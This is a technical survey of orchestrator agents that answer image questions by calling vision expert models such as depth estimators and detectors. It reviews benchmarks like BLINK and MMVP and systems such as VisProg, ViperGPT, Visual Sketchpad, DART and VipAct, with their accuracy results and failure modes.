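# Orchestrator agents that call vision expert models: how they work and what the evidence shows

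## Vision-language models, vision expert models and the tests used to compare them

An orchestrator agent is a language or vision-language model that answers questions about an image by calling specialised vision models, such as object detectors and depth estimators, and reasoning over their outputs. In a typical task, it is given a photograph of a street marked with two small red circles, labelled A and B, and must say which marked point is nearer the camera. People almost always get this right, but a general-purpose model that can describe the street at length may still pick the wrong circle. A depth estimator can measure which point is nearer but can't interpret the question. An orchestrator combines the two kinds of model, and researchers want to know when the combination beats a single model, why, and where it fails.

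### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Many papers call this a "multimodal large language model". *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) describes the usual design as a vision encoder, a projection module and a language model. The encoder divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The projection module converts those lists into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question.

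Fine detail can be lost before the language model processes a picture. Wu and Xie's own system shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels across, giving a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 tokens. In a photograph 2,240 pixels wide, a street sign 40 pixels wide shrinks to 4 pixels, less than a third of one patch, and its lettering is lost. Later models accept much larger pictures, often by cutting them into tiles and using more tokens, so they lose less detail, but each token still represents a block of pixels.

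An encoder can lose exact positions, counts and depth even when the picture is large enough. Wu and Xie's encoder is CLIP, which its developers trained to match images with captions. A caption such as "two people crossing a road" fits the picture whether the nearer person is five metres away or eight, so this training does little to make the encoder record the distance. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports many pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically, although they look plainly different to a person. It sorts the differences into nine visual patterns, including orientation, count and relative position. Two VLMs built on CLIP tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. That correlation rests on only nine patterns, and some of them may be hard for any model.

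Errors may also arise in the parts of a VLM that come after the encoder. *Blinded by Language* compares VLMs with the vision encoders inside them and reports that the full models recognise objects 10 to 15% less accurately than their own encoders do, so some of what the encoder captures must go unused. The full models did better on counting and on relations between objects, so the language model also contributes something to perception. Visual information is also hard to express in words. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, point out how hard it is to pinpoint a spot in an image through language.

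### What vision expert models return

A vision expert model does one visual task and usually outputs a measurement or a location. The types of output differ enough that an orchestrator has to handle each one differently.

An object detector takes an image and, in many versions, a phrase naming what to look for, and returns a list of detections. Each detection usually contains a category label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a box defined by four coordinates (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*). One can then count cars by counting boxes, though the total depends on the lowest confidence score one accepts. A segmenter returns a mask, which marks every pixel that belongs to the object or region. Masks are useful when the outline or area matters, or when a box around one object would include a large part of another.

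A depth estimator takes a single ordinary photograph and returns a depth map, a grid with one value for each pixel. In the maps that Janjua and colleagues use, values run from 0 to 1, and larger values mean nearer. Other estimators give distance, where larger values mean farther, and an orchestrator that confuses the two conventions will get the wrong answer even from a perfect map. Values on a relative scale like this one are not distances in metres, so they show little beyond which of two points is nearer.

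Optical character recognition (OCR) tools return the text they find in an image, generally with the position of each string. Embedding models turn an image or image region into a long list of numbers, and a similarity tool compares two of these lists and returns a single score. The score does not show in what way the images are alike. Two photographs of the same chair from different sides may score lower than photographs of two different chairs from the same side.

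Some tools have narrower uses. A marker detector finds circles or boxes drawn on an image and returns their coordinates. A matching model returns pairs of points that show the same spot in two views of a scene. An optical flow model estimates how each part of the picture moved from one image to the next.

The same result can reach the orchestrator as text or as a picture. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *VIPACT*, built the VipAct system around an orchestrator. Its depth estimator returns a grey-scale image, while its object detector returns both a picture with boxes drawn on it and a text list of the boxes. Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, object that outside experts need extra computation and memory, and that each network in the chain can introduce errors. They instead train a VLM to produce its own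 approximate depth maps and boxes as it reasons.

### Orchestrators, specialised agents and function calls

The orchestrator is the model that plans, calls tools, reads their results and gives the final answer. A tool is anything the orchestrator can call, including vision expert models and simple image operations such as crop-and-zoom, which cuts out part of an image and enlarges it. The orchestrator can also call a specialised agent as a tool. This agent is a VLM with a narrow prompt, for instance to describe one image or to compare two. It returns a description in words, and it may miss the same things in an image as the orchestrator, since both are VLMs.

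The orchestrator reaches its tools by function calling. Its prompt contains a list of functions, with a description of what each one does, what it needs and what it returns. When the model needs a tool, it writes a short piece of structured text naming a function and filling in the inputs. For the two red circles, a call might look like this:

```
{"function": "depth_at_points",
 "image": "street.jpg",
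 "points": {"A": [412, 530], "B": [655, 498]}}
```

An ordinary program, not the model, reads the text and runs the depth estimator on the photograph. It then looks up the values at the two pixels and adds them to the model's input, say 0.71 for A and 0.38 for B. This result is called an observation. Larger values mean nearer here, so the orchestrator can answer "A". The orchestrator first needs accurate coordinates for the circles, perhaps from an earlier call to a marker detector. If circle A sits on a thin railing, an error of a few pixels returns the depth of the wall behind it. The full sequence of reasoning steps, calls and observations for one question is called a trajectory. Most systems set a turn limit, which is the maximum number of rounds of tool calls allowed.

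### BLINK and HardBLINK

The question about the two circles comes from BLINK, a benchmark on which much of this research relies. Fu and colleagues recast 14 classic computer vision tasks as 3,807 multiple-choice questions that people can mostly answer at a glance. They wanted questions that could not be answered from a caption. When they gave a text-only model detailed captions, which included the positions of the circles, it did no better than guessing.

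The table gives the sub-tasks, with the number of questions in the test half of the benchmark.

| Sub-task | Question | Test questions | Chance (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Which of two marked points is nearer? | 124 | 50 | 99.19 |
| Counting | How many objects of a given kind are there? | 120 | 25 | 93.75 |
| Object localisation | Which of two boxes fits the object better? | 125 | 50 | 98.00 |
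| Spatial relation | Does a stated relation between two objects hold? | 143 | 50 | 98.25 |
| Multi-view reasoning | Did the camera move left or right? | 133 | 50 | 92.48 |
| Visual correspondence | Which of four points shows the same spot in another image? | 172 | 25 | 99.42 |
| Semantic correspondence | Which of four points is the matching part of a similar object? | 140 | 25 | 96.07 |
| Functional correspondence | Which of four points serves the same use? | 130 | 25 | 80.77 |
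| Jigsaw | Which of two pieces fits the gap? | 150 | 50 | 99.00 |
| Visual similarity | Which of two images is more like a third? | 136 | 50 | 96.70 |
| Art style | Which of two paintings shares a third one's style? | 117 | 50 | 95.30 |
| Relative reflectance | Which of two surfaces is darker, or are they alike? | 134 | 33.33 | 95.14 |
| Forensic detection | Which of four images is a real photograph? | 132 | 25 | 100.00 |
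| IQ test | Which image completes the pattern? | 150 | 25 | 80.00 |

The human score for each task is the average of two people, both coauthors of the paper, so it is closer to the best that attentive experts can do than to what the general public would score. Fu and colleagues report an overall human average of 95.70%, which matches the mean of the 13 sub-tasks other than the IQ test.

Only some sub-tasks have an obvious expert model. A depth estimator gives direct information about relative depth, for example, but no standard tool measures whether two paintings share a style. Janjua and colleagues test only six sub-tasks, which they chose because a tool can supply relevant information for each. This fairly tests what tools can do when they fit the question, but it doesn't show how much they help on questions chosen without tools in mind.

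The sub-tasks are also small. With 124 questions, a system whose true accuracy is 75% has a 95% margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way, so differences of two or three points between systems mean little on their own. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (2025) partly addresses this by running each of the 150 jigsaw questions eight times and reporting confidence intervals. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 150 puzzles.

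HardBLINK, by Bigverdi and colleagues, is a harder version of the depth question. It uses the same 124 images with three, four or five markers instead of two, and the model must name the nearest one. The prompt omits the answer choices and the number of markers. All the markers are at about mid-height so that a model can't guess from height alone, since higher points in ordinary photographs tend to be farther away.

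Fu and colleagues took the answers to BLINK's original depth questions from human annotations. For HardBLINK, Bigverdi and colleagues placed the new markers with the help of depth maps from Depth Anything, a widely used depth estimator, and they call these maps ground truth. An orchestrator that calls Depth Anything on HardBLINK therefore gets information very close to the correct answers. If it scores highly, that is good evidence that it can read a depth map, but weaker evidence that it can judge depth in the world.

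### MMVP and the high-resolution tests

Tong and colleagues built MMVP from image pairs that CLIP confuses. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They then wrote a question about the visible difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right, which produced 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25% and giving the same answer for both images earns nothing. Human participants answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, but this figure is not directly comparable with the stricter pair scores. Because every pair was chosen to make an encoder fail, error rates on MMVP will overstate how often a VLM goes wrong on everyday photographs.

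Other tests measure how well models see small details in large images. V\*Bench, which Wu and Xie released with their search method, has 191 images averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. In 115 questions the model must identify an object's attribute, such as its colour or material, and in 76 it must identify the relative position of two objects. Humans score 98.95% overall, and guessing scores 35.99%. HR-Bench uses 4K and 8K images, and human accuracy on it is 87%. Both tests are difficult mostly because the model must find the right spot and see it at sufficient size. Cropping and zooming alone may be enough for that, so a gain on these tests is not by itself evidence that vision expert models help.

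### Kinds of study and what they can establish

Researchers have examined orchestrators in several ways, and the designs support quite different conclusions.

- Whole-system comparisons run an orchestrator and a single model on the same questions. They establish which is more accurate on those questions. They cannot say why, since the orchestrator usually has longer prompts and more reasoning steps as well as tools.
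- An ablation removes one component and measures the drop in accuracy. This ties performance to a part of the system, with the complication that parts can stand in for one another: a component may look dispensable only because another one covers for it.
- Some experiments keep a tool's result fixed and change only its form, for example from a picture to a list of numbers. They isolate how well a model uses what it receives. Where the experimenters supply the result themselves, nothing follows about whether the model would have called the right tool.
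- Training experiments teach a model to use tools, either by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example trajectories, or by reinforcement learning, in which better answers earn more reward. Training can also improve the model's own perception. To separate the two effects, one has to compare tool-free accuracy, which the model reaches with no tools, with tool-available accuracy, which it reaches when it may call them.
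- In causal studies, researchers tamper with the tool result, perhaps by swapping a correct depth map for a wrong one, and watch whether the answer changes. This is the most direct evidence that an answer depends on a tool. Dependence is not the same as benefit, however, and a model that follows a wrong map faithfully will score worse for it.
- Benchmarks with error analyses sort failures by type. They are good at locating weak points, but the categories rest on someone's judgement, and the share of errors in a category does not tell us how much accuracy a repair would win back.
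- Applied systems, in surgery or document processing for instance, test whether the approach survives real material. Their results bundle the orchestrator together with tools and data from one field, so it is hard to know what would carry over to another.

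## Programs written in advance and agents that look after each step

An orchestrator can plan every tool call before any tool runs, or it can choose each call after reading the previous result. VisProg and ViperGPT, two influential systems from 2022 and 2023, write the whole plan first as a computer program. MM-ReAct and Visual Sketchpad choose each step as they go.

### Writing the whole program first

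*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg. GPT-3, a text-only language model, receives a question along with example questions and the programs people wrote for them. It then writes a program for the new question without receiving the image. An ordinary interpreter runs the program on the image line by line. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as an object detector, a cropping function or a small VLM that answers simple questions.

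One of the hand-written examples asks for the colour of the curtain to the right of a mirror. Its program has four lines:

1. `BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='mirror')` runs the detector and stores a box around the mirror.
2. `IMAGE0=CropRight(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)` keeps only the part of the picture to the right of that box.
3. `ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the curtain?')` puts a simpler question to the VLM, which receives only the cropped picture.
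4. `RESULT=ANSWER0` returns the VLM's answer.

Because the interpreter stores every intermediate result, a person can see which step failed. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected these results on a task of naming people and objects in photographs, then reworded their instructions. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 63.7 to 75.7.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) replaced VisProg's small custom language with ordinary Python, which adds arithmetic, sorting, loops and conditions. Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, receives the question and a description of the available functions but, as in VisProg, not the image. For example, when asked how many muffins each child can fairly have, it writes a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides 8 by 2.

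Both systems beat the models they called. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg scored 50.5%, against 47.8% for ViLT, its question-answering model, used alone. The 50.5% came from a vote over five runs, and a single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the VLM it called. Its gain was larger on RefCOCO, where a system must draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. It scored 72.0 there, against 55.0 for its own detector. Models trained for these tasks did much better, scoring 94.0 on RefCOCO and 72.1% on GQA.

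### Why these programs fail

The language model writes the program without knowing exactly what the picture will contain. If the room in the curtain example has two mirrors and the detector picks the wrong one, line 2 crops the wrong region, and line 3 still returns a colour. If the muffin program's detector misses one muffin, the program divides 7 by 2, rounds down and returns 3, with no indication that the answer may be wrong. Small error rates also add up. If each of four steps is independently right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer, the program is right only about 66% of the time.

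The programs also depend heavily on the hand-written examples. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen, 2024) counts 10 to 16 examples per benchmark for ViperGPT and 16 to 31 for VisProg. Some contain advice that fits only one benchmark, such as "clothing requires returning the person". Stanic and colleagues ran ViperGPT's published code on RefCOCO with GPT-3.5-turbo, because OpenAI had withdrawn Codex. It scored 60.5 instead of 72.0, and the change of model may explain much of that drop. With the same model but no examples, it scored only 46.7.

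Stanic and colleagues also found fallbacks in the code. If a program failed to return a box, the code supplied an average box, and if a program crashed on GQA, it used BLIP-2's answer. Some of the published accuracy may therefore come from default guesses or from BLIP-2 alone. ViperGPT's result on NExT-QA, a multiple-choice test about videos where guessing would score 20%, also looks weaker when compared with a text-only model. ViperGPT scored 60.0%, while a language model that received only the questions and answer options scored 53.3%.

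### Attempts to repair them

Stanic and colleagues made the programs easier to write by adding ready-made functions for spatial relations and for "before" and "after" in videos. Without these functions, a model asked for the second person from the right would often sort the people from left to right and wrongly take the second in the list. On the researchers' own version of ViperGPT, built with different models, the functions raised the score on RefCOCO from 38.4 to 42.3 and on NExT-QA from 11.5% to 57.6%.

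They then replaced the hand-written examples with the best programs the system wrote for 16 questions with known answers, which brought the RefCOCO score to 47.3. They also had the system try again when a program crashed. Showing the model its error message didn't help, but asking for a new program did, and so did lowering the detector's confidence threshold after a failed detection. The final score was 51.2. The system retries only when a program fails to run, so it doesn't correct a program that runs without crashing but uses the wrong box.

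Other researchers have worked on the vision models that the programs call. SDVP trains them to copy a stronger teacher model. CLOVA uses a language model to find the faulty step, then collects extra training data for it. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) introduced EVPG, which does neither. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 VisProg runs on each of three benchmarks and traced most errors to the vision models and very few to the programs. In 2022, Gupta and Kembhavi had found that faulty programs were the main source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of questions. Wan and colleagues used a much newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the programs.

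Training the vision models inside a program is hard for two reasons. The benchmark supplies the right final answer but not the right box for the mirror. An ordinary program also keeps only the top-scoring result at each step, and this all-or-nothing choice stops the training signal from reaching earlier steps. EVPG treats the program as a graph of probabilities and keeps every candidate. The probability of an intermediate answer *a* is

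P(*a*) = Σₖ P(box *k*) × P(*a* | crop from box *k*)

Suppose the detector gives one mirror a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the VLM answers "red" with probability 0.9 for the first crop and 0.2 for the second. The overall probability of "red" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. When a program joins two conditions with "and", EVPG multiplies their probabilities, and for "or", it takes one minus the probability that both are false. The final probability varies smoothly with the settings of both vision models, so training on final answers can adjust both.

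With BLIP as the VLM, this training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2, a test of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs. Deliberately corrupting a fifth of the training programs lowered GQA accuracy by only 0.1 points. Wrong boxes are less common after training, but Wan and colleagues still run the programs in the usual way, so a wrong box affects every later step.

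Meanwhile, single VLMs were improving quickly. The table compares program-writing systems with single models. Its last two rows come from *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Compositional Reasoning via Joint Image and Language Decomposition* (Kanda, Dalal and colleagues, 2026), which both use ViperGPT as a baseline for their own systems. A-OKVQA tests everyday knowledge about photographs, and CLEVR contains long questions about computer-generated shapes. The set-ups differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

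| Source | Test | Program-writing system (%) | Single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi | GQA | VisProg: 50.5 | ViLT: 47.8 |
| Surís and colleagues | GQA | ViperGPT: 48.1 | BLIP-2: 44.7 |
| Stanic and colleagues | GQA | Improved ViperGPT: 33.4 | PaLI-3: 40.1 |
| Wan and colleagues | GQA | VisProg with InternVL1.5: 56.3 | InternVL1.5: 63.2 |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | A-OKVQA | ViperGPT with newer models: 49.9 | Qwen2.5-VL: 61.3 |
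| Kanda and colleagues | CLEVR | ViperGPT with GPT-4: 49.9 | GPT-4V: 45.2 |

The InternVL1.5 row is the fairest comparison because both sides use the same VLM, and using a program lowers the score by about seven points. Untrained VisProg still scored 56.2% with a newer detector and VLM, so better parts alone did not close the gap. In the A-OKVQA row, a fairly small language model wrote the code, which probably lowered ViperGPT's score. CLEVR is the exception, perhaps because its questions chain together many counts and comparisons, which code handles well.

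Programs may still have an advantage on unfamiliar material. Wan and colleagues trained InternVL1.5 on GQA and tested it on questions about images from a different collection, Open Images. It scored 44.7% when trained and run inside VisProg and 42.7% when trained and used alone. Their explanation is that small steps, such as naming what a person in a crop is wearing, vary less between collections than whole questions do.

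### Deciding after each result

*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes MM-ReAct, a system built around a text-only version of ChatGPT. The system does not make a full plan. ChatGPT receives the image's file path, which reveals nothing about the picture but lets it specify which file a tool should open. To call a tool, it writes a request beginning with the watchword "Assistant,", and the result comes back as text. ChatGPT then either makes another request or answers the user.

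A detector's boxes, for example, become a list of names and corner coordinates. In one conversation, the tools located a frisbee near the top of a picture and a man lower down, and ChatGPT inferred from the coordinates that the frisbee was above the man. Yang and colleagues give examples like this but no accuracy figures, because they lacked suitable benchmarks. They also note that some visual information may be hard to convey in words, and that the tool descriptions had to fit into a 4,096-token context.

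Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, gave the same kind of loop to VLMs such as GPT-4o, which can look at the pictures that tools return. Each round has three parts. The model writes a thought about what to do next, then an action in Python, and then receives an observation, which may be a new image. All three join the context for the next round:

context at step *t* + 1 = (context at step *t*, thought, action, observation)

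The loop ends when the model issues a "Terminate" action and gives its answer. Sketchpad and ViperGPT both write Python. ViperGPT writes the whole program before any of it runs, whereas Sketchpad can write a few lines, look at the output and revise its plan. When asked whether some cookies in a photograph lie on top of others, Sketchpad requests a depth map and then answers from the map.

Sketchpad's tools and loop together raised GPT-4o's accuracy on vision tasks by an average of 8.6 points. On V\*Bench, which tests small details in large images, accuracy rose 14.3 points to 80.3%. Hu and colleagues argue that Sketchpad is more accurate and robust than VisProg or ViperGPT because it can change its plan. But both gains are over GPT-4o without tools, so they don't show how much comes from looking at the result after each step. One of Sketchpad's tools also searches the picture through 16 overlapping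 windows, which would help on V\*Bench even under a fixed plan.

### Whether the orchestrator sees the image

A text-only orchestrator can't check a tool's result against the image. If MM-ReAct's detector labels a cat as a dog, ChatGPT can call another tool, but it can't inspect the image itself. Some newer systems still use this design, including the surgical system MedClaw, whose orchestrator never receives the video.

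REDI, which Kanda and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference EACL in 2026, gives its orchestrator both the question and the image. A segmentation model first numbers the objects so that all the agents can refer to them consistently. The orchestrator then chooses the relevant types of visual information from segmentation, material, depth and colour, and writes a sub-question for each. A "blind" agent handles any part of the question that doesn't need the image.

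For a depth question, a specialised agent reads a depth map and lists the objects from front to back. An agent that reports low confidence tries again. The orchestrator compares the agents' replies with one another and with the image, and can overrule them. REDI sends out its sub-questions in advance, somewhat as VisProg does, but leaves the last step to a model that can see the image.

Kanda and colleagues tested this last step by making every agent reply that it knew nothing. Accuracy on CLEVR fell to 44.8%, close to GPT-4V's 45.2% on its own, so the orchestrator evidently relied on its own view of the image. A text-only orchestrator would have had to guess. An orchestrator can easily ignore a reply of "I don't know", but a confident wrong answer might lower accuracy further.

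With its agents working normally, REDI raised GPT-4V's accuracy on CLEVR to 61.2%. Removing the segmentation agent lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, the depth agent by 7.1, the material agent by 5.9 and the colour agent by 4.3. CLEVR suits this design unusually well because its questions are about the size, material, colour and position of simple shapes. The gains were about half as large on two broader tests, SEED-Bench (69.1% to 78.0%) and MMBench (75.5% to 83.7%).

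In a sample of 100 CLEVR questions, perception errors fell from 16 to 8, while errors in comparing objects stayed at 7. The orchestrator can also make mistakes when it combines the replies. In one worked example from the paper, it has to decide whether two groups contain the same number of objects. It finds no objects in either group but answers "No", even though the counts are equal. The full system averages 7.8 model calls per question. Without the retries, it averages 3.6 and scores 58.4% on CLEVR.

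### What triggers a call

In MM-ReAct and Sketchpad, the orchestrator calls a tool whenever it judges that it needs one. A model that is confidently wrong may never ask. REDI chooses its agents according to the topics in the question, and VisTA learns which tools to choose through reinforcement learning. DART, the system of Sivakumaran and colleagues, instead looks for disagreement between several VLMs. It works in five steps:

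1. Three VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL, MiniCPM-o and Ovis2) answer the question separately, each with its reasoning and a confidence score.
2. A language model reads their answers, lists the points of disagreement and picks tools to settle them. If one VLM describes some planes as green and the others describe them as blue, it calls a tool that reports the attributes of objects.
3. A language model compares each VLM's answer with each tool result and marks it 1 for agreement or 0 for conflict. The average is that VLM's agreement score, so a VLM that matches two of three results scores 0.67.
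4. The VLMs read one another's answers, the tool results and the scores, and then answer again. Their instructions are to treat tool results as fact unless they notice a real mistake.
5. Ovis2, one of the three VLMs, chooses the final answer from the revised ones.

Four of the tools are specialised models for finding named objects, detecting objects, judging spatial relations and reading text. The other three use a general VLM with narrow prompts for captions, attributes and reasoning.

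DART scored 68.9% on A-OKVQA, compared with 64.6% for the best single VLM when it answered five times and took the most common answer. DART without its tools scored 65.7%, so most of its lead seems to come from the tools and only about a point from the discussion between different models. The gain from the tools depended on the specialised models, since accuracy without them fell to 65.6%, no better than with no tools. Removing only the object detector made no difference, probably because the tool that finds named objects does much the same job. The test has 1,135 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly three points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

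The lead over a debate without tools was narrower on two other tests. DART scored 65.5% against 63.1% on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, and 82.5% against 81.3% on NaturalBench, a set of questions chosen to mislead VLMs. For M3D, which asks about medical scans, Sivakumaran and colleagues added a medical VLM as a tool. DART scored 57.8% overall, just above the 56.4% of Qwen2.5-VL alone, but it scored 55.9% on questions about abnormalities, below Qwen2.5-VL's 60.0%. Further rounds of tool calls and discussion didn't help on A-OKVQA, where accuracy was 68.4% after the second round and 68.5% after the third. They suggest that minor disagreements sidetrack the later rounds.

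All this took DART about 33 seconds per question, partly because of inefficient code, while Qwen2.5-VL needed 0.16 seconds. A larger version of Qwen2.5-VL took 0.64 seconds but scored only 62.7% on A-OKVQA, so it was not an adequate substitute for DART in this case.

Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all three VLMs make. If they all miss the same small object, the language model in step 2 has no disagreement to resolve with a tool. Shared mistakes are likely to be common, since VLMs tend to have similar perceptual weaknesses. Using different models helps. DART found an average of 1.32 disagreements per question with three different VLMs, but only 0.49 with three copies of Ovis2.

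## The orchestrator's loop: planning, choosing tools, combining results and stopping

DART calls a tool when three VLMs disagree. Most orchestrators have no such outside signal, so a single model has to decide what information it needs, which tool to call, whether to accept the result and when to answer. VipAct is a good example of this process because Zhang and colleagues give its full algorithm and prompts. They released VipAct in 2024 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. It raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on ten BLINK sub-tasks by about ten points.

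### VipAct's orchestrator and its tools

The orchestrator is GPT-4o, which receives the images and the question. Its prompt describes the tools as Python functions and specifies an output format. The output begins with a "Task Requirement", an analysis of what would decide between the answer options. For the two red circles, that might be which object each circle marks and how far each object is from the camera. The orchestrator then repeats the same cycle of thought, action and observation as Visual Sketchpad until it can give a final answer. The plan is only text in the context, so the orchestrator can drop it if a result makes it unsuitable.

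Three of the tools are specialised agents. Each is another copy of GPT-4o with its own prompt:

- The captioning agent describes one image. The orchestrator can give it a "focus", such as the cars in a street scene.
- The visual prompt agent describes marks drawn on an image, such as circles and arrows, and above all what each one points to.
- The comparison agent describes how several images are alike and how they differ, again with an optional focus.

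Each agent works in a separate context, which Zhang and colleagues argue frees it from distractions such as the rules about output format. But the agent doesn't have access to the other tools' findings unless the orchestrator includes them in the focus.

The other five tools are vision expert models: a marker detector, the smallest version of Depth Anything V2 for depth, YOLOv8 for object detection, SAM (the Segment Anything Model) for segmentation, and CLIP for scoring the similarity of two images from −1 to 1.

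The CLIP tool is poorly suited to MMVP, one of VipAct's two test sets. Every image pair in MMVP is one that CLIP confuses, so the tool will tend to report a close match when the question is about a difference. The comparison agent is a better choice for these pairs, but the orchestrator has to determine that itself.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are a set of images V, a question q, a VLM, a set of tools and a limit K on the number of passes through the loop. The version that Zhang and colleagues published at AAAI has 19 lines:

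- **Line 1** gives the VLM the list of tools, which makes it the orchestrator.
- **Line 2** puts the images and the question into the first prompt.
- **Line 3** sets the pass counter t to zero and creates an empty state S, which will record what the system finds.
- **Line 4** starts the loop, which continues while t is below K and S contains no final answer.
- **Line 5** tests whether the state requires a tool.
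- **Line 6** selects the tool with the highest "utility" in the current state: T\* = argmax Utility(Tᵢ, S).
- **Line 7** runs that tool and stores its output as the observation Oₜ.
- **Lines 8 to 10** add any picture in the observation to V, so the orchestrator can look at a depth map just as it looks at the photograph.
- **Lines 11 to 14** apply when line 5 finds no tool to run. The orchestrator reads the prompt and writes its next piece of text, and a program splits that text into its parts.
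- **Lines 15 and 16** add the new information to the prompt and the state, and add 1 to t.
- **Lines 17 to 19** close the loop, extract the answer and return it.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues define line 5 as a text search and line 6 as the orchestrator's choice of tool, although both lines look like calculations. In line 5, the program checks whether the orchestrator has written the label "Action:" or "Action Input:". In line 6, the orchestrator names a tool without computing a score, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as evaluating utility "implicitly". The VLM therefore makes both decisions by its own judgement when it writes its text in line 12, and the program carries them out. The program also detects the end of the task by searching for a label, "Final Answer:".

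This makes the loop depend on exact formatting. Zhang and colleagues tried a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, as the orchestrator. It didn't keep to the format, so the program could not find any tool requests to carry out.

### Computing whether a call is worthwhile

A program can also calculate whether to run a tool. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, placed a small classifier between the orchestrator's request and the tool. Ideally, it would estimate the value of each call:

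value = P(final answer correct | run the call) − P(final answer correct | skip the call)

Nobody can observe both terms in one run, because the system either makes the call or skips it. Liu and colleagues therefore asked their orchestrator, Qwen3-VL-30B, for its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The calls corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time, made a right answer wrong 9.9% of the time, and left the answer unchanged the other 78.3% of the time.

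They then trained the classifier to recognise calls that corrected an answer in a run that ended correctly. Its input is the text of the trajectory, without the image. With the classifier, the orchestrator made 1.02 calls per question instead of 2.73, and average accuracy changed little.

The before-and-after test undervalues calls that help the orchestrator use the results of other calls. In the two-circle question, the marker detector's coordinates don't show which circle is nearer, so that call would probably leave the answer unchanged, but the orchestrator needs them to read the depth map at the right places. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can miss such delayed benefits, so the 78.3% includes some useful calls.

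### What the orchestrator knows about its tools

When the orchestrator chooses a tool by judgement, a lot depends on how the prompt describes the tools. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train the Agent, Not the Expert*, give detailed tool descriptions to their orchestrator, VisHarness, which finds, outlines and counts objects. One tool accepts only a noun, or a colour and a noun, such as "yellow bus". Another accepts longer phrases, such as "the woman who is drinking water", but it returns only the centre of each object and can time out on crowded images. Its description includes a warning that it sometimes produces neat rows of meaningless points, so the orchestrator can recognise the fault and try something else.

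Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, go further and put the choice of tools into the prompt. Their system answers questions about optical illusions, using a Gemini Flash model and simple tools such as line drawing and cropping. The prompt contains instructions to sort each question into a category, such as line straightness or colour comparison, and a recommended sequence of tools for each category. In the logs, the model mostly followed these recommendations. Someone has to foresee the types of question, but doesn't have to write a new program for each one. When the test set included colour bands stacked in a new direction, the existing instructions still applied.

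### The two circles, step by step

The table shows how VipAct's loop handles the two-circle question. The scene and numbers are invented. Grey values in the depth map run from 0 to 255, and brighter means nearer.

| Pass (t) | What acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orchestrator | Decides that it must identify both marked points and compare their distances. Requests the marker detector. |
| 1 | Marker detector | Returns A at (412, 530) and B at (655, 498). |
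| 2 | Orchestrator | Requests a depth map. |
| 3 | Depth estimator | Returns a grey-scale map, which the program adds to the images. |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Writes code to read the map at the two points. |
| 5 | Python | Returns 97 for A and 141 for B, so B appears nearer. |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Notices that A seems to be on a railing in front of B. Calls the visual prompt agent. |
| 7 | Visual prompt agent | Reports that A marks the top bar of a railing near the camera and B marks a car door behind it. |
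| 8 | Orchestrator | Suspects that the reading for A missed the thin bar. Writes code to read a small square around A. |
| 9 | Python | Returns values near 97 for most of the square, but 182 along a narrow strip. |
| 10 | Orchestrator | Concludes that the strip is the bar and gives A as the final answer. |

Read literally, the algorithm uses two passes for every tool call, one to write the request and one to carry it out. Five calls and an answer therefore take 11 passes, so with K set to 10, the loop would have ended just before the orchestrator gave its answer.

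### When results conflict

In pass 5, the depth map contradicts the orchestrator's own view of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues make the orchestrator responsible for resolving such conflicts and checking the facts, but the algorithm has no rule for doing so, such as ranking the tools by reliability or requiring a second measurement. The orchestrator could just as easily have accepted the first reading and answered B.

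It might have been right to do so. If circle A marks the wall behind the railing, 97 is the correct value and the agent's description is wrong. This mistake is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to link a circle to a foreground object when the circle marks the background. The agent and the orchestrator are the same model, so their agreement about the railing is weaker evidence than it seems.

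In one of VipAct's recorded failures, an agent misleads the orchestrator. The image shows some apples and an orange on the same plate, but the camera angle makes the apples look higher. The agent misjudges their positions, and the orchestrator accepts its judgment and answers incorrectly.

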